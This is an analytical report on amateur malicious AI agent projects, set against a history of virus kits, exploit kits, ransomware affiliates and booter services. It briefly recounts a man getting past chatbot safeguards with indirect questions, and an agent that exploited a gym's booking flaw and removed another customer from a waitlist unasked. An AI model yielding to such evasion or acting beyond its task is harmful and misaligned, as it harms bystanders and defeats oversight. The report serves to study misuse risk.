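# Amateur malicious AI agents and the misuse threat from low-skill users

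## What an amateur malicious agent project is

An amateur malicious agent project is an attempt by a private individual, outside any state agency or professional criminal group, to have an AI system pursue a harmful goal with little supervision. Hobbyists have been able to try this since 2023, when free software appeared that let a chatbot's underlying model act on a computer by itself instead of only answering questions. The best-known early attempt, ChaosGPT, had the goal of destroying humanity. When Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* covered it, its only effect had been two tweets to an account with 19 followers. By 2026 the victims included ordinary companies. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a beginner had breached 14 companies with commercial AI tools. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI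 agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) described a hacker who got into the websites of more than 100.

Cases this different need some common vocabulary, part of it from computer security and part from AI.

### Vulnerabilities, malware and agents

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do things to a computer system that its owner did not intend. The definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards body, includes poor security procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code, and it covers weaknesses triggered by accident. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability. Malware is software designed to harm the owner of the machine it runs on. Ransomware is a common kind of malware that encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. An attack may involve all of these or hardly any. For example, a thief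 with a stolen password does not need an exploit.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in response to what a user types. By itself it does nothing else. A user who asks a chatbot for code still has to copy it, run it, read the error message and ask another question, and each step takes some knowledge.

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools, see the results and act again. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, distinguishes the model from the scaffold and explains how the two were combined in programming tools. Developers trained models to include in their text requests for actions such as reading or writing a file. The scaffold finds those requests,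 carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next request. Auto-GPT, the program ChaosGPT was built on, was an early general-purpose scaffold. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI already offered to any paying customer, so the new part was the loop. An amateur who downloads a scaffold and pays for access to a model therefore gets an agent without building either part.

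Agents can also break into systems when nobody wants them to. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian office worker who asked an agent to book him a place in a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software, reserved classes months further ahead than the system allowed, and removed another customer from a waitlist without being asked. Sharma calls this Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack. It was not a malicious project as this report uses the term, because no person chose the harmful goal.

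### Skill and purpose

A low-skill operator is a person who could not carry out the attack unaided, whatever their motive. Skill is judged against the particular attack, so a competent web developer can be a low-skill operator when she tries to write ransomware. "Script kiddie" is older, derogatory hacker slang for someone who attacks with other people's tools without understanding them. Hughes and colleagues report the shorter "skid" from the forums, where it covers apprentices who start out that way and may or may not learn more. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research institute RAND, that a script kiddie once could not exploit even a known vulnerability without code from a more skilled programmer. They add that agents now write and run such code on demand. The operator still needs as much help as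 before, but can get it from an agent instead of a person.

A stunt project is a malicious-looking project whose maker mainly wants attention, amusement or a demonstration. The term describes the maker's purpose and can apply at any skill level. Purpose is harder to establish than skill, because the evidence is often the maker's own word, given after the project has drawn attention.

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning expert with a YouTube channel, trained a language model on 134.5 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and sexism, and used bots to post its output there. Fortune (2022) reported 15,000 posts from nine of these bots. *Automated Trolling*, an academic account, puts the total at about 30,000 within a few days, including a second round after users had spotted the first. Kilcher called it a "prank and light-hearted trolling"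 (AI Business, *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*), but hundreds of AI researchers and developers condemned it. The bots were simpler than agents because they only posted text, and building them required someone who could train a model.

Malicious projects that novices make as jokes are harder to document, because few people put their names to them. The closest fit is probably susvsex, an extension for a popular code editor that appeared in the editor's official marketplace under the publisher name suspublisher18. It had ransomware functions, which the publisher openly disclosed in the public description. In SC Media's *AI-generated ransomware extension found on Visual Studio Marketplace*, John Tuckner of the security firm Secure Annex points to signs of AI generation such as excessive comments and "sloppy" implementation. The disclosure suggests that the publisher was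 not a thief, and an expert would probably have written tidier code, but both inferences are guesses about an unknown person. A competent person testing whether the marketplace checked its uploads might have left much the same traces.

Ryuki Hayashi is a clearer case. In March 2023, the former factory worker from Kawasaki, Japan, who had no expertise in malware, used generative AI tools to assemble a program resembling ransomware. Arab News reports that he had read online how to question chatbots well and got around their safeguards by asking many indirect questions. He never obtained another program he needed to use the malware, and police believe it did no damage. They discovered it only after arresting him a year later. The blog post *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relays a newspaper report that the Tokyo District Court sentenced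 him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for a four-year prison term.

A person's skill helps show how much of the result the AI supplied. Kilcher's bots drew a lot of attention, but they are poor evidence of what a beginner can do because Kilcher was not one. Purpose matters for judging what the person would have done next. Hayashi would presumably have continued if the missing program had turned up, whereas someone pulling a stunt usually stops once people have noticed it.

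### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the best tools they would otherwise have used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that people most often use the word more loosely, for any change in human performance attributable to AI access. The paper avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. This caution is fair, since Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which software developers expected early-2025 AI tools to speed them up but took 19% longer over their tasks.

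Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial in which one group gets the AI and another does not. The result depends on what the second group is allowed to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in 100 novices can complete an attack on a practice machine with a search engine, 40 can with a free package from the internet, and 45 can with an agent. The agent multiplies the success rate by nine compared with the search engine, but produces only five more successes per 100 novices than the package. If the package is already available, only the second comparison measures what the agent changed.

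Some AI developers have written this stricter baseline into their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that sets its danger threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the framework considers uplift to non-experts. For cyberattacks, it considers whether a "moderately skilled actor", with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject, gains the ability to find valuable new vulnerabilities. An AI system could therefore give beginners a lot of help with known vulnerabilities and remain below the cyberattack threshold.

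The fact that an AI wrote working malware for a beginner does not, on its own, show that the beginner gained anything, because the baseline is what they could already download for free. In *SourceFinder*, Rokon, Islam and colleagues (2020) searched GitHub, the largest public site for sharing software, with 137 keywords and collected about 97,000 projects. They then trained a classifier to pick out the ones that held malware source code, and it found 7,504. In tests, about 89% of the projects it flagged did contain malware source code, so several hundred of the 7,504 are probably mistakes. Some of the rest surely do not work, since the classifier used only titles, descriptions and file names and did not run any code. Even allowing for many such failures, thousands of examples were freely available more than two years before ChatGPT.

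But free malware is often outdated. Hughes and colleagues observe that criminals tend to give their tools away once these have lost much of their effect, and security software is good at recognising code it has seen before. Public archives also don't cover every target, and where nobody has published code for a particular weakness, an agent that writes it on demand gives a script kiddie a large uplift. The useful comparison is therefore how well AI-written and free malware work on a defended machine, and how much money and effort each requires. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the old scripts often require less. They also distrust laboratory demonstrations as a guide, since what experienced researchers manage with good equipment may never be practical for people on the forums.

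*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. With a chatbot, the human always contributes something. With an agent, the AI-alone score may converge with the combined score, at which point the operator's skill no longer affects the result. The number of attacks also matters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine models of cyberattack and estimates for each how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm follows. An agent that makes no single attack better can still raise the total harm if it lets one person try a hundred targets in an evening.

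### From intention to harm

A low-skill person who would like to attack somebody has to get through several steps before any harm, or any profit, comes of it:

1. Wanting to attack, and wanting it enough to persist after the first failures.

2. Getting a capability, which may be malware, an exploit, a rented service or an agent.

3. Running it, which includes choosing a target, making the thing work and fixing it when it stops.

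4. Getting past safeguards and defenders. Safeguards are the AI provider's means of preventing misuse, such as refusals, automatic filters and account bans; defenders are the people and software protecting the target.

5. Avoiding arrest, at least for long enough to finish.

6. Cashing out, or turning access or stolen data into money.

The steps don't always happen in this order. Hayashi ran into the chatbots' safeguards and got past them while he was still on the second step, then failed at the third because he lacked one program. Some attackers can also skip a step. A vandal who wipes a company's files has done the damage without earning anything, and a prankster may not care who knows his name.

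Criminologists have a related scheme that follows a whole criminal trade over years, whereas the list above follows one person. Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage curve from earlier work by Anderson and co-authors. The stages are preconditions, barriers to entry, routes to larger scale, bottlenecks along those routes, the response of defenders, and saturation, when too many criminals compete for the same victims. The two schemes overlap at the bottlenecks, because a trade stops growing at the step where most individuals get stuck.

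As a rough hypothetical, suppose 1,000 people want to attack. Half of them get a capability, 40% of those get it running, 20% of those beat the defences, 90% of the remainder stay free long enough, and a quarter of these make money, so nine people succeed. If agents gave all 1,000 a working capability, the number of successes would rise to 18 at most, because half the people already pass that step. Making arrest impossible would add one success, while tripling the success rate against defenders would bring the total to 27. If agents drew in another 1,000 would-be attackers, the total would double even with no improvement at any later step.

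The figures are again invented, and real steps are not independent. People drawn in by easy tools are likely to be less patient and careful than earlier operators, and so to do worse at the later steps. Defenders also have AI, which may lower the odds of success at the fourth step while agents raise them at the second and third. The question for each step is whether agents make it easier for a low-skill operator than the ready-made help available since the 1990s, and by how much.

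## Virus-writing groups and virus construction kits

A computer virus is a program that spreads between machines by copying itself into other programs or onto disks. In 1982, Rich Skrenta, a 15-year-old high school student in Pennsylvania, wrote Elk Cloner, one of the first viruses to spread widely. It infected Apple II home computers and displayed a short poem, which users could clear by restarting.

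For most of the next two decades, hobbyists wrote viruses without trying to make money from them, so they had no need to cash out, and in some countries they broke no law. They shared finished viruses and source code, and from about 1990 they also shared virus construction kits. A kit is a ready-made package that lets a user produce or launch attacks without writing them. Virus construction kits let people who could not program make a virus by choosing options.

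### Bulgaria and the virus exchanges

The most productive virus-writing scene of the late 1980s was in Bulgaria. The state had copied Western computers and taught programming widely, but programmers could hardly sell their work because everybody pirated software. In 1988 a Bulgarian computer magazine published a translated article about viruses. Foreign viruses arrived soon afterwards, and local programmers took them apart and rewrote them, partly as a competition to make them smaller. By early 1991 Bulgarians had written more than 160 viruses.

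Most of these people wrote viruses for fun. One of them, known as T.P., wrote a virus, then a program to stop it, then a better virus to beat the program, and made about 50 versions. He took care not to destroy anyone's data. His viruses escaped because he shared a computer with people who ignored his warnings. Two school pupils in Varna collected infected files to plot how fast their viruses were spreading.

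The programmer who called himself Dark Avenger appeared in the spring of 1989 with a virus known as Eddie. He built it "to be lethal", according to *On the Trail of the Dark Avenger* (Shapiro, 2023). It gradually overwrote random parts of the disk, so by the time the owner noticed, the backups were probably damaged too. Eddie infected computers across Europe and in the USA and Mongolia. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian antivirus researcher whom Dark Avenger repeatedly attacked, calls him a "techno-path" and Bulgaria's other virus writers merely irresponsible or childish.

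The Bulgarian scene had dozens of members, but only eight of its 160 or so viruses became at all common in the West. Dark Avenger wrote six of them and T.P. wrote the other two. Both were unusually good programmers.

Virus writers' work reached less skilled people through bulletin boards, computers that users dialled into by telephone to exchange files. A student in Sofia ran one for viruses and gave anyone who contributed a new virus access to his whole collection, which held about 300 by 1991. At least one member wrote a virus to get that access. When electricity shortages shut the Sofia board in 1992, Virus Bulletin (1992), a British trade journal, described a Californian board, The Hell Pit, as the most active in the world. The Hell Pit offered hundreds of live viruses to callers who used false names.

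The Hell Pit belonged to Phalcon/Skism, which formed when two New York virus-writing circles merged. In 1992 the group claimed about 12 members aged 15 to 23. It published an electronic magazine, *40Hex*, from 1991 to 1998. A teenager with a modem could therefore find working viruses, instruction and other virus writers before the best-known kits existed, and any judgement of what the kits added has to use that access as its baseline.

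### Why they did it

Sarah Gordon, an antivirus researcher at IBM, spent years interviewing virus writers. The Independent's *A virus is not always the product of a sick mind* describes her study comparing 60 of them with the stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Most were within the ethical norms for their age. Nearly all were male, and they tended to be young, middle-class and respectful of authority. They often wrote viruses just because they could, or because somebody had said they couldn't.

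Gordon's explanation was that young people often know something is wrong and do it anyway, as a teenager may stay out after curfew. She expected them to "age out", as most delinquents do. Her 1994 paper had sorted virus writers into types, which Stanford University's *Social Implications of Computer Viruses* summarises. The adolescent type, for example, was aged 13 to 17 and had released at least one virus. *Throwback Thursday* (Gordon, 1999) followed up her original subjects over several years. The former virus writer had not started again, and the college student had stopped. She expected the adolescent to stop too, but had lost contact with the employed adult.

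Gordon's sample of four people is a small basis for a general rule, and the one she lost from it was the most mature. The Bulgarian histories fit her account, since T.P. had lost interest and stopped by about 1989, and another prolific writer moved on to antivirus software because viruses had become too easy to be interesting. But Gordon also saw the age of virus writers rising. In one well-known group the average age was 23 and the oldest member was 33, and she had talked to writers in their forties. She warned against generalising about virus writers at all (Jackson, 1999, *Profiler analyzes the enemy*).

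Fear of arrest also seems to have deterred this group, since people who write viruses for fun have little reason to risk prison. In March 1999 the Melissa virus caused enough disruption for investigators to trace its source, and virus websites closed. According to Gordon, many writers wiped their hard drives and resolved to lie low, and some were furious with whoever had released Melissa.

### The Virus Creation Laboratory

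Virus construction kits opened virus writing to people who wanted to do it but lacked the skill. The first appeared around 1990. The Virus Creation Laboratory (VCL) drew the most attention. A programmer calling himself Nowhere Man, of the group NuKE, announced it on The Hell Pit on 5 July 1992.

Nowhere Man promised in the documentation that the kit would cut the time needed to write a virus from days or weeks to a few minutes. The user picked effects from a menu, with on-screen help, and the program generated the virus. Nowhere Man boasted that it would "redefine the virus-writing community". The kit was free, and he offered technical support and invited bug reports. The Independent's *Nowhere Man offers computer virus revenge* opened with a hypothetical employee who wants to get back at a vindictive boss but lacks the programming skills.

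Virus Bulletin examined the kit's viruses the same summer and called them "extremely primitive" and the danger "minimal". They could infect only one type of program file, and they often failed to return control to the infected program, which then stopped working. A virus spreads when people keep using and copying infected programs, so one that breaks its host is easy to notice and unable to spread. The kit's installer also failed on some machines.

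The security company F-Secure is even harsher, calling VCL "a rather shoddy piece of work" and saying that most of its viruses don't work properly. But the German security consultant Fuhs wrote in *Virus Construction Kits* (1994) that VCL produced fully functional and stable viruses. Some menu choices may have worked better than others. F-Secure's most detailed example supports its own view. Somebody in South Africa used VCL to make a virus called Genocide, which appeared there in August 1994. It was meant to wreck every drive in the machine on 1 August, but because of a programming error it could damage only floppy disks. It then displayed a message saying that all data was lost.

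The evidence on how much harm the kits did is patchy, but it suggests they did very little. Virus Bulletin's monthly tables for May, June and July 1992 list a total of 126 incidents reported to it in the UK, and none of the viruses named came from a kit. VCL had only just come out, so its absence is not informative, but the older Virus Construction Set had been available for a year or two. That kit had led to just one well-known virus. Hand-written viruses by Dark Avenger and T.P. appear in the same tables several times.

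In July 1992, someone who wanted revenge on an employer could also download a finished virus from the same board that offered VCL, quite possibly one by a much better programmer than Nowhere Man. The advantage of using VCL was that it produced a virus no antivirus company had seen before, with a message chosen by the user. VCL's uplift therefore depended largely on whether antivirus programs could recognise a new virus from a known kit.

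### Why kit viruses were easy to recognise

Antivirus scanners of the period worked mainly by searching files for short sequences of code typical of a particular virus. Researchers had to obtain a sample of each new hand-written virus and pick out such a sequence, unless the virus was a close copy of an earlier one.

A kit, however, assembles every virus from the same stock of parts. The Virus Construction Set was the extreme case. In a September review of the kits, Virus Bulletin (1992) found no differences in code between any two viruses the set made, so a single pattern caught them all. Later kits varied their output more, but Fuhs found that they still built each virus around large chunks of identical code. Researchers could also download the kits and make as many samples as they liked, without waiting for a victim to send one in.

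Defenders used the same approach on the Mutation Engine, which worried them much more. Dark Avenger released it early in 1992, and other virus writers could add it to their own viruses to change the viruses' appearance with every copy. The Christian Science Monitor reports that he supplied instructions and a support telephone number that nobody answered. The engine disguised viruses but did not write them, so its users had to know how to program, and by September Virus Bulletin could name only a handful of viruses that contained it. The journal's technical editor used the engine to produce more than a million disguised files overnight, and his own scanner detected all of them.

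The Mass-Produced Code Generator, which Phalcon/Skism published in *40Hex* in July 1992, was probably the hardest of that year's kits to deal with. The user filled in a settings file and received source code, which still had to be turned into a working program. The code varied more than VCL's, and the user could edit it further. Virus Bulletin said it was impractical to write one detection pattern for everything the new kits might produce, and reported that researchers dreaded receiving a disk in the post with a thousand new viruses made in a single weekend.

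Two other kinds of protection still worked well. Heuristic scanners, which search for suspicious features instead of known viruses, caught every sample the journal's reviewers made with either kit. Checksumming programs record the state of each file and raise an alarm when it changes, so they need no information about the virus. Two years later Fuhs wrote that all good scanners found kit-made viruses, though he expected better kits to change this.

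Programmers were best able to disguise a kit's output but least needed the kit. Complete beginners released the output unchanged, in its most recognisable form. The makers' vanity made the viruses even easier to recognise. Nowhere Man, who wrote the VCL kit, asked users to leave a five-character VCL label in every virus as credit for his months of work. He also claimed copyright on all viruses made with the kit and forbade antivirus companies to use any of the code for detection. Virus Bulletin ignored him, and a barrister writing in the same issue thought a court would have little sympathy. F-Secure lists tens of known viruses made with a later kit, most of which contain that kit's name and version number.

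Scanners protected only those who ran them. Fuhs knew of at least one disgruntled employee who used kits to make several viruses and infected the company's computers. The person responsible for security there had never heard of the threat. This is the revenge story from the newspaper, and it worked because the attacker was already inside and didn't need a virus that could spread across the world or last for months.

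### Christopher Pile

The British programmer Christopher Pile, who called himself the Black Baron, is sometimes listed among the kit makers. His SMEG, like Dark Avenger's engine, hid viruses from antivirus programs, and he wrote it for others to use. He also used it on two viruses of his own, Pathogen and Queeg. In November 1995 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for creating and spreading them, in the first prosecution of its kind in England and Wales.

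Pile was an expert, so his case belongs with Dark Avenger's rather than with the beginners'. He was sentenced for what he did with his own tool.

### The Anna Kournikova worm

In February 2001, Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old student and computer shop employee from the Dutch town of Sneek, used a kit to make and release a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. His worm is the best argument against dismissing kits. It arrived as an email attachment that looked like a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova, and opening it sent out more emails. The worm did not alter files, but the traffic slowed some networks and crippled others.

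De Wit did not write the Kournikova worm from scratch. Virus Bulletin's *'Kournikova' writer loses appeal* (2002) identifies it as a variant of VBSWG, a family of worms made with a generator of the same name. On appeal he argued that he had not understood what the worm would do, but Techdirt's *Virus Writer's Conviction Upheld* (2002) reports that he had thousands of sample viruses on his computer. Collecting viruses takes interest and patience but not much programming.

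Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author on trial* reports that he said he wanted to test a claim that email users had learned nothing from the Love Bug, a virus that spread in May 2000. Many people caught spreading viruses have given similar explanations, but his is at least consistent with the worm, which had no destructive function.

Nobody established how much damage the Kournikova worm did. Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author gets community service* says it infected millions of computers, but this is a round number in a law firm's news item. In a letter to the Dutch court, the FBI put the damage at $166,000. The Register's *Anna Kournikova virus author stands trial* (2001) says the figure came from reports by 55 firms, or about $3,000 each, while de Wit's lawyers maintained that the damage was minimal. The court set the letter aside for lack of detail. The 55 firms were surely only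 some of those affected, so $166,000 is probably too low. But even if the true total was many times higher, the damage per infected machine would have been small, since cleaning up mostly meant deleting emails and restarting mail systems.

Prosecutors asked for 240 hours of community service and the confiscation of his computer. The court gave him 150 hours, with 75 days in custody as the alternative. According to The Register, the court took into account that he was a first-time offender and had turned himself in. He lost his appeal in October 2002. Many in the antivirus industry thought the sentence far too light, and it was much lighter than Pile's 18 months.

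The generator's worms resembled one another, the same weakness VCL's viruses had. In 1992, viruses spread mostly on disks, often over months, so a journal that printed new patterns once a month could keep up. But an email worm could reach a great many machines within a day, so even one that researchers could easily identify was a threat to companies that had not updated their scanners or had none.

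The other difference was that the worm relied on bait. It did nothing until a recipient opened the attachment, so its success depended less on the quality of the code than on how many people wanted to see the picture. De Wit could judge the picture's appeal as well as any expert. The message in an email worm persuaded people to open the file, whereas the message a VCL user chose was almost useless because the virus had already spread or failed by the time anyone saw it.

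His success was still unusual. Kits like this could produce a new worm in minutes, but only a few of those worms became famous. Some of the others presumably had less enticing bait or bad luck in their first few hours. A thousand beginners with a weak tool can produce one serious outbreak even if the tool hardly helps the average user. Therefore, neither the number of viruses made with a kit nor a test of a typical one is a good measure of harm.

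Money played almost no part in the early virus-writing scene. One of the earliest kits, the French GENVIR, let users design a virus but required a payment of 120 francs to produce it. Fuhs could not say whether anyone ever paid. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) describes how organised gangs running "multi-million-dollar rackets" had since taken over from script kiddies and lonely teenagers. These gangs were willing to pay for kits that worked.

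## Exploit kits and rented attack services

The virus construction kits of the 1990s were mostly free, and their makers had little reason to keep them working once antivirus companies had caught up. Programmers who sold attack software for a living had to maintain it, because customers stopped paying when it failed. Many later found that they earned more by renting the software than by selling it, so they ran it themselves and charged people who could never have operated it. Renting out attack tools, infrastructure and support in this way is called crime as a service.

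Zeus, a program for stealing online banking details, was first sold as a product and later offered as a service. From 2007 its sellers charged several thousand dollars a copy. Buyers still had to find or write a settings file for each bank they wanted to attack and infect the victims' computers themselves. After the source code leaked, nobody needed to buy a copy. Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* how people with moderate skills then began to set up and maintain other people's copies of Zeus for a monthly fee. Many criminals evidently could not use the free program without paid help. The thousands of free malware projects on GitHub are therefore probably less useful to beginners than their number suggests.

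### What an exploit kit did for its customer

An exploit kit is a package of exploits for weaknesses in web browsers and their add-ons, such as Flash and Java. Kits ran on web servers, and most visitors arrived from hacked websites that silently redirected them. The kit checked which browser and add-ons a visitor had and tried a matching exploit. If it worked, the kit installed whatever malware the kit's customer had chosen. A visitor with out-of-date software could be infected without opening or agreeing to anything.

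The first well-known kit, MPack, dates from 2006. Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, examined 77,000 malicious web addresses and ran the malware they delivered in the spring of 2012. They found 32 malware families spreading this way through only a handful of kits.

Early kits sold for a single fee. A licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in November 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole's author instead rented out servers with the kit already installed, from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month. He registered the web addresses, added new exploits and supported customers for as long as they rented. This saved customers a lot of work, since the addresses that delivered exploits lasted a median of only 2.5 hours.

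Customers still had to supply malware and victims, but they could buy both. Some services paid website owners $0.80 to $3 for every thousand visitors sent to them, and screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed it infecting 9 to 14% of visitors. At those rates, $3 of traffic would infect about 100 computers, or roughly three cents each. The real cost was surely higher, because the services accepted traffic of any quality and added their own margin. They also sold infections directly, so a customer only had to provide malware and pay for each computer it reached.

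### Blackhole and its author

Blackhole appeared in 2010 and led the market for three years. Its author, a Russian named Dmitry Fedotov, called himself Paunch. Russian police arrested him and his team in October 2013, when he was 27, and in April 2016 a court sentenced him to seven years in a penal colony. Blackhole probably contributed to the theft of tens of millions of dollars from small and mid-sized businesses, according to Krebs on Security (2016), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs.

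Estimates of Blackhole's market share vary widely. Grier and colleagues found it behind 29% of the malicious addresses in their data. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats a claim that it accounted for 95% of malicious addresses found in the second half of 2011 and more than half of all web threats in 2012. Blackhole is unlikely to have fallen from 95% to 29% within months at the height of its popularity, so the figures probably describe different collections of addresses. The 29% figure is safer to use because Grier and colleagues explain how they gathered their data.

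Blackhole did not survive its author's arrest, since a kit that nobody updates loses value as people update their browsers. Its customers could turn to other kits. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* names Angler, Neutrino, Magnitude and Rig as kits that soon followed Blackhole in spreading ransomware, and states that at least 18% of known ransomware families arrived through exploit kits. That figure is a share of families, not attacks, so it can't be compared with the 29% to measure the arrest's effect.

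The lasting decline came a few years later. Angler, by then the leading kit, vanished in June 2016, shortly after Russian police arrested the gang behind banking malware called Lurk. Browsers were already updating themselves automatically, and their makers were blocking Flash and Java, which had supplied most of the weaknesses. These changes probably did more than the arrests to end the trade, because they hurt every kit at once, while arresting a kit's author sent his customers to a competitor. However, the two happened too close together to fully separate their effects.

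### Ransomware through affiliates

In ransomware gangs, a core group writes the ransomware and runs the website where victims pay. Affiliates break into companies and install it, and the two sides split the ransom. SC Media's *Cybercrime, Inc* describes the most profitable groups as platforms that earn high rewards at low risk by supporting lower-level criminals.

Affiliates of this kind were behind two of the best-known attacks of 2021. In May, an affiliate used ransomware from a group called DarkSide to attack Colonial Pipeline, which shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The attackers got in with a stolen password. In July, an affiliate of the REvil group attacked Kaseya, whose software other firms used to manage their customers' computers, and through that software reached up to 1,500 businesses.

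"Lower-level" is a relative term here. DarkSide interviewed applicants before accepting them, because an affiliate who could not get into a company's network earned no money for the group. Affiliates rented the malware, the payment system and help with negotiation, but they had to break in themselves or buy access from another specialist. The most lucrative branch of the trade therefore offered little to complete beginners. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) finds it paradoxical that criminals who trust one another so little built such a specialised industry. Interviewing applicants is one way to cope with that distrust, and it also shuts out amateurs.

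### Denial-of-service attacks for a monthly fee

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a computer or website with traffic from many machines until ordinary users can't get through. It steals nothing and usually stops within minutes. Activists used such attacks in protest, with volunteers directing their own computers at a target. The attacks then spread to online gaming, where cutting off an opponent for a few minutes can win a match. Websites known as booters began to sell the attacks.

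Most booter operators advertise their services as tools for testing one's own server. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports prices from a few dollars a month, with unlimited use for about $20. An attack typically lasts five to ten minutes. It can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server, but seldom a major site. Teenagers have used booters to disrupt online school exams. *More Amazon than Mafia* (Musotto and Wall, 2020) examines the operations and payments of one booter and finds a business model much like a legitimate online shop's.

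Booter customers are among the least skilled attackers on record. After police seized many booters in December 2022, Vu and colleagues logged visits to the seized sites. Only about 2% came through a public proxy, a simple way to hide one's IP address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Many customers wrongly believed that using a booter was legal.

### Mirai and its copies

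A botnet is a network of infected machines under one person's control, and some booters use one to produce their traffic. The Mirai botnet appeared in 2016 and at its height controlled several hundred thousand devices, mainly cameras, home routers and similar devices whose owners had never changed the factory password. Three Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, created it, and they were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017. They had connections to the Minecraft server hosting business, in which knocking a competitor offline could win its customers.

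At the end of September 2016 Jha posted the source code on a hacking forum, apparently so that investigators would find it on other people's computers as well as his own. Others were soon running their own versions. On 21 October a group used one of these to attack Dyn, a company that directed browsers to the right address for many popular websites, making Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for many people. One participant, who later pleaded guilty, was under 18 at the time. Prosecutors said the group had been aiming at Sony's PlayStation gaming network.

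Capable programmers wrote Mirai, but some of the people who copied it after its release could not have built it themselves. Paunch's arrest ended Blackhole, but arresting Mirai's programmers could not stop others from using Mirai, because the code had been public for a year. But each copy needed somebody to run it, and Collier and colleagues quote one member of a chat channel who wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it". The copies also competed for the same badly protected devices.

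### What police takedowns achieved

In December 2018 the FBI seized the websites of 15 booters. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looked like, then examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two network providers. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one of the booters soon returned at a new address.

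Four years later the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Dutch police tried again on a larger scale. Some of Vu's team had been testing and ranking booters every week to help the agencies choose targets. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Of the 48, 23 never returned and 25 reopened, half of those within 19 hours. The reopened sites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones.

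After the takedown, the number of DDoS attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40%, then recovered within about six weeks. The takedown may not have caused the whole drop, because attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four datasets had shown a significant drop the previous year without any takedown. In May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses, mostly from booters they had already targeted. All 11 booters came back, typically within two days, and the researchers found no clear effect on the number of attacks.

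Part of the reason is that in both waves the police missed two booters that accounted for over half of all the attacks booters reported on their own websites. New small booters also opened to replace those that had closed. Many customers already knew where else to go, since a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them.

Efforts aimed at customers were cheaper and, in one case, lasted longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that using one was a crime. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. In 2022 the agency also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. Forum members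 noticed, and some advised others to avoid booters altogether. Vu and colleagues also found that hardly anyone on the forum they studied still described booting as legal, a common belief five years earlier.

### How a criminal service grows

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats criminals as founders of start-up companies and describes six stages in the growth of a criminal trade, from preconditions to saturation. Unlike start-up founders, criminals can't raise investment and must pay for growth out of profits. *Cybercrime gangs as tech startups*, a post by the same researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, compares their finances to those of an ice-cream stall.

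Booters fit the account well. They emerged because attackers could use a large number of misconfigured machines to magnify traffic, and millions of online gamers had a reason to want attacks. Customers faced almost no barriers to entry. Operators had to find servers and people able to run them, and many had started out as customers. They grew by selling subscriptions, advertising on forums and renting their spare capacity to smaller booters.

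Payment was an early bottleneck for booters. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to them, and their revenue dropped sharply. They moved to cryptocurrency, which is less convenient for a teenager with a few dollars to spend. The largest hacking forum had already closed its booter section and banned booter advertisements in October 2016, which scattered customers across separate chat channels. For a long time, not many people worked to stop booters. Few victims report a ten-minute attack, and police prefer to warn users, whom they believe to be mostly minors, and prosecute operators. Most booters earn very little, which suggests that there are already about as many as customers will support.

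Booters required no skill from their customers, but bottlenecks on the supplier's side still limited the trade's growth.

### Dull work and a few suppliers

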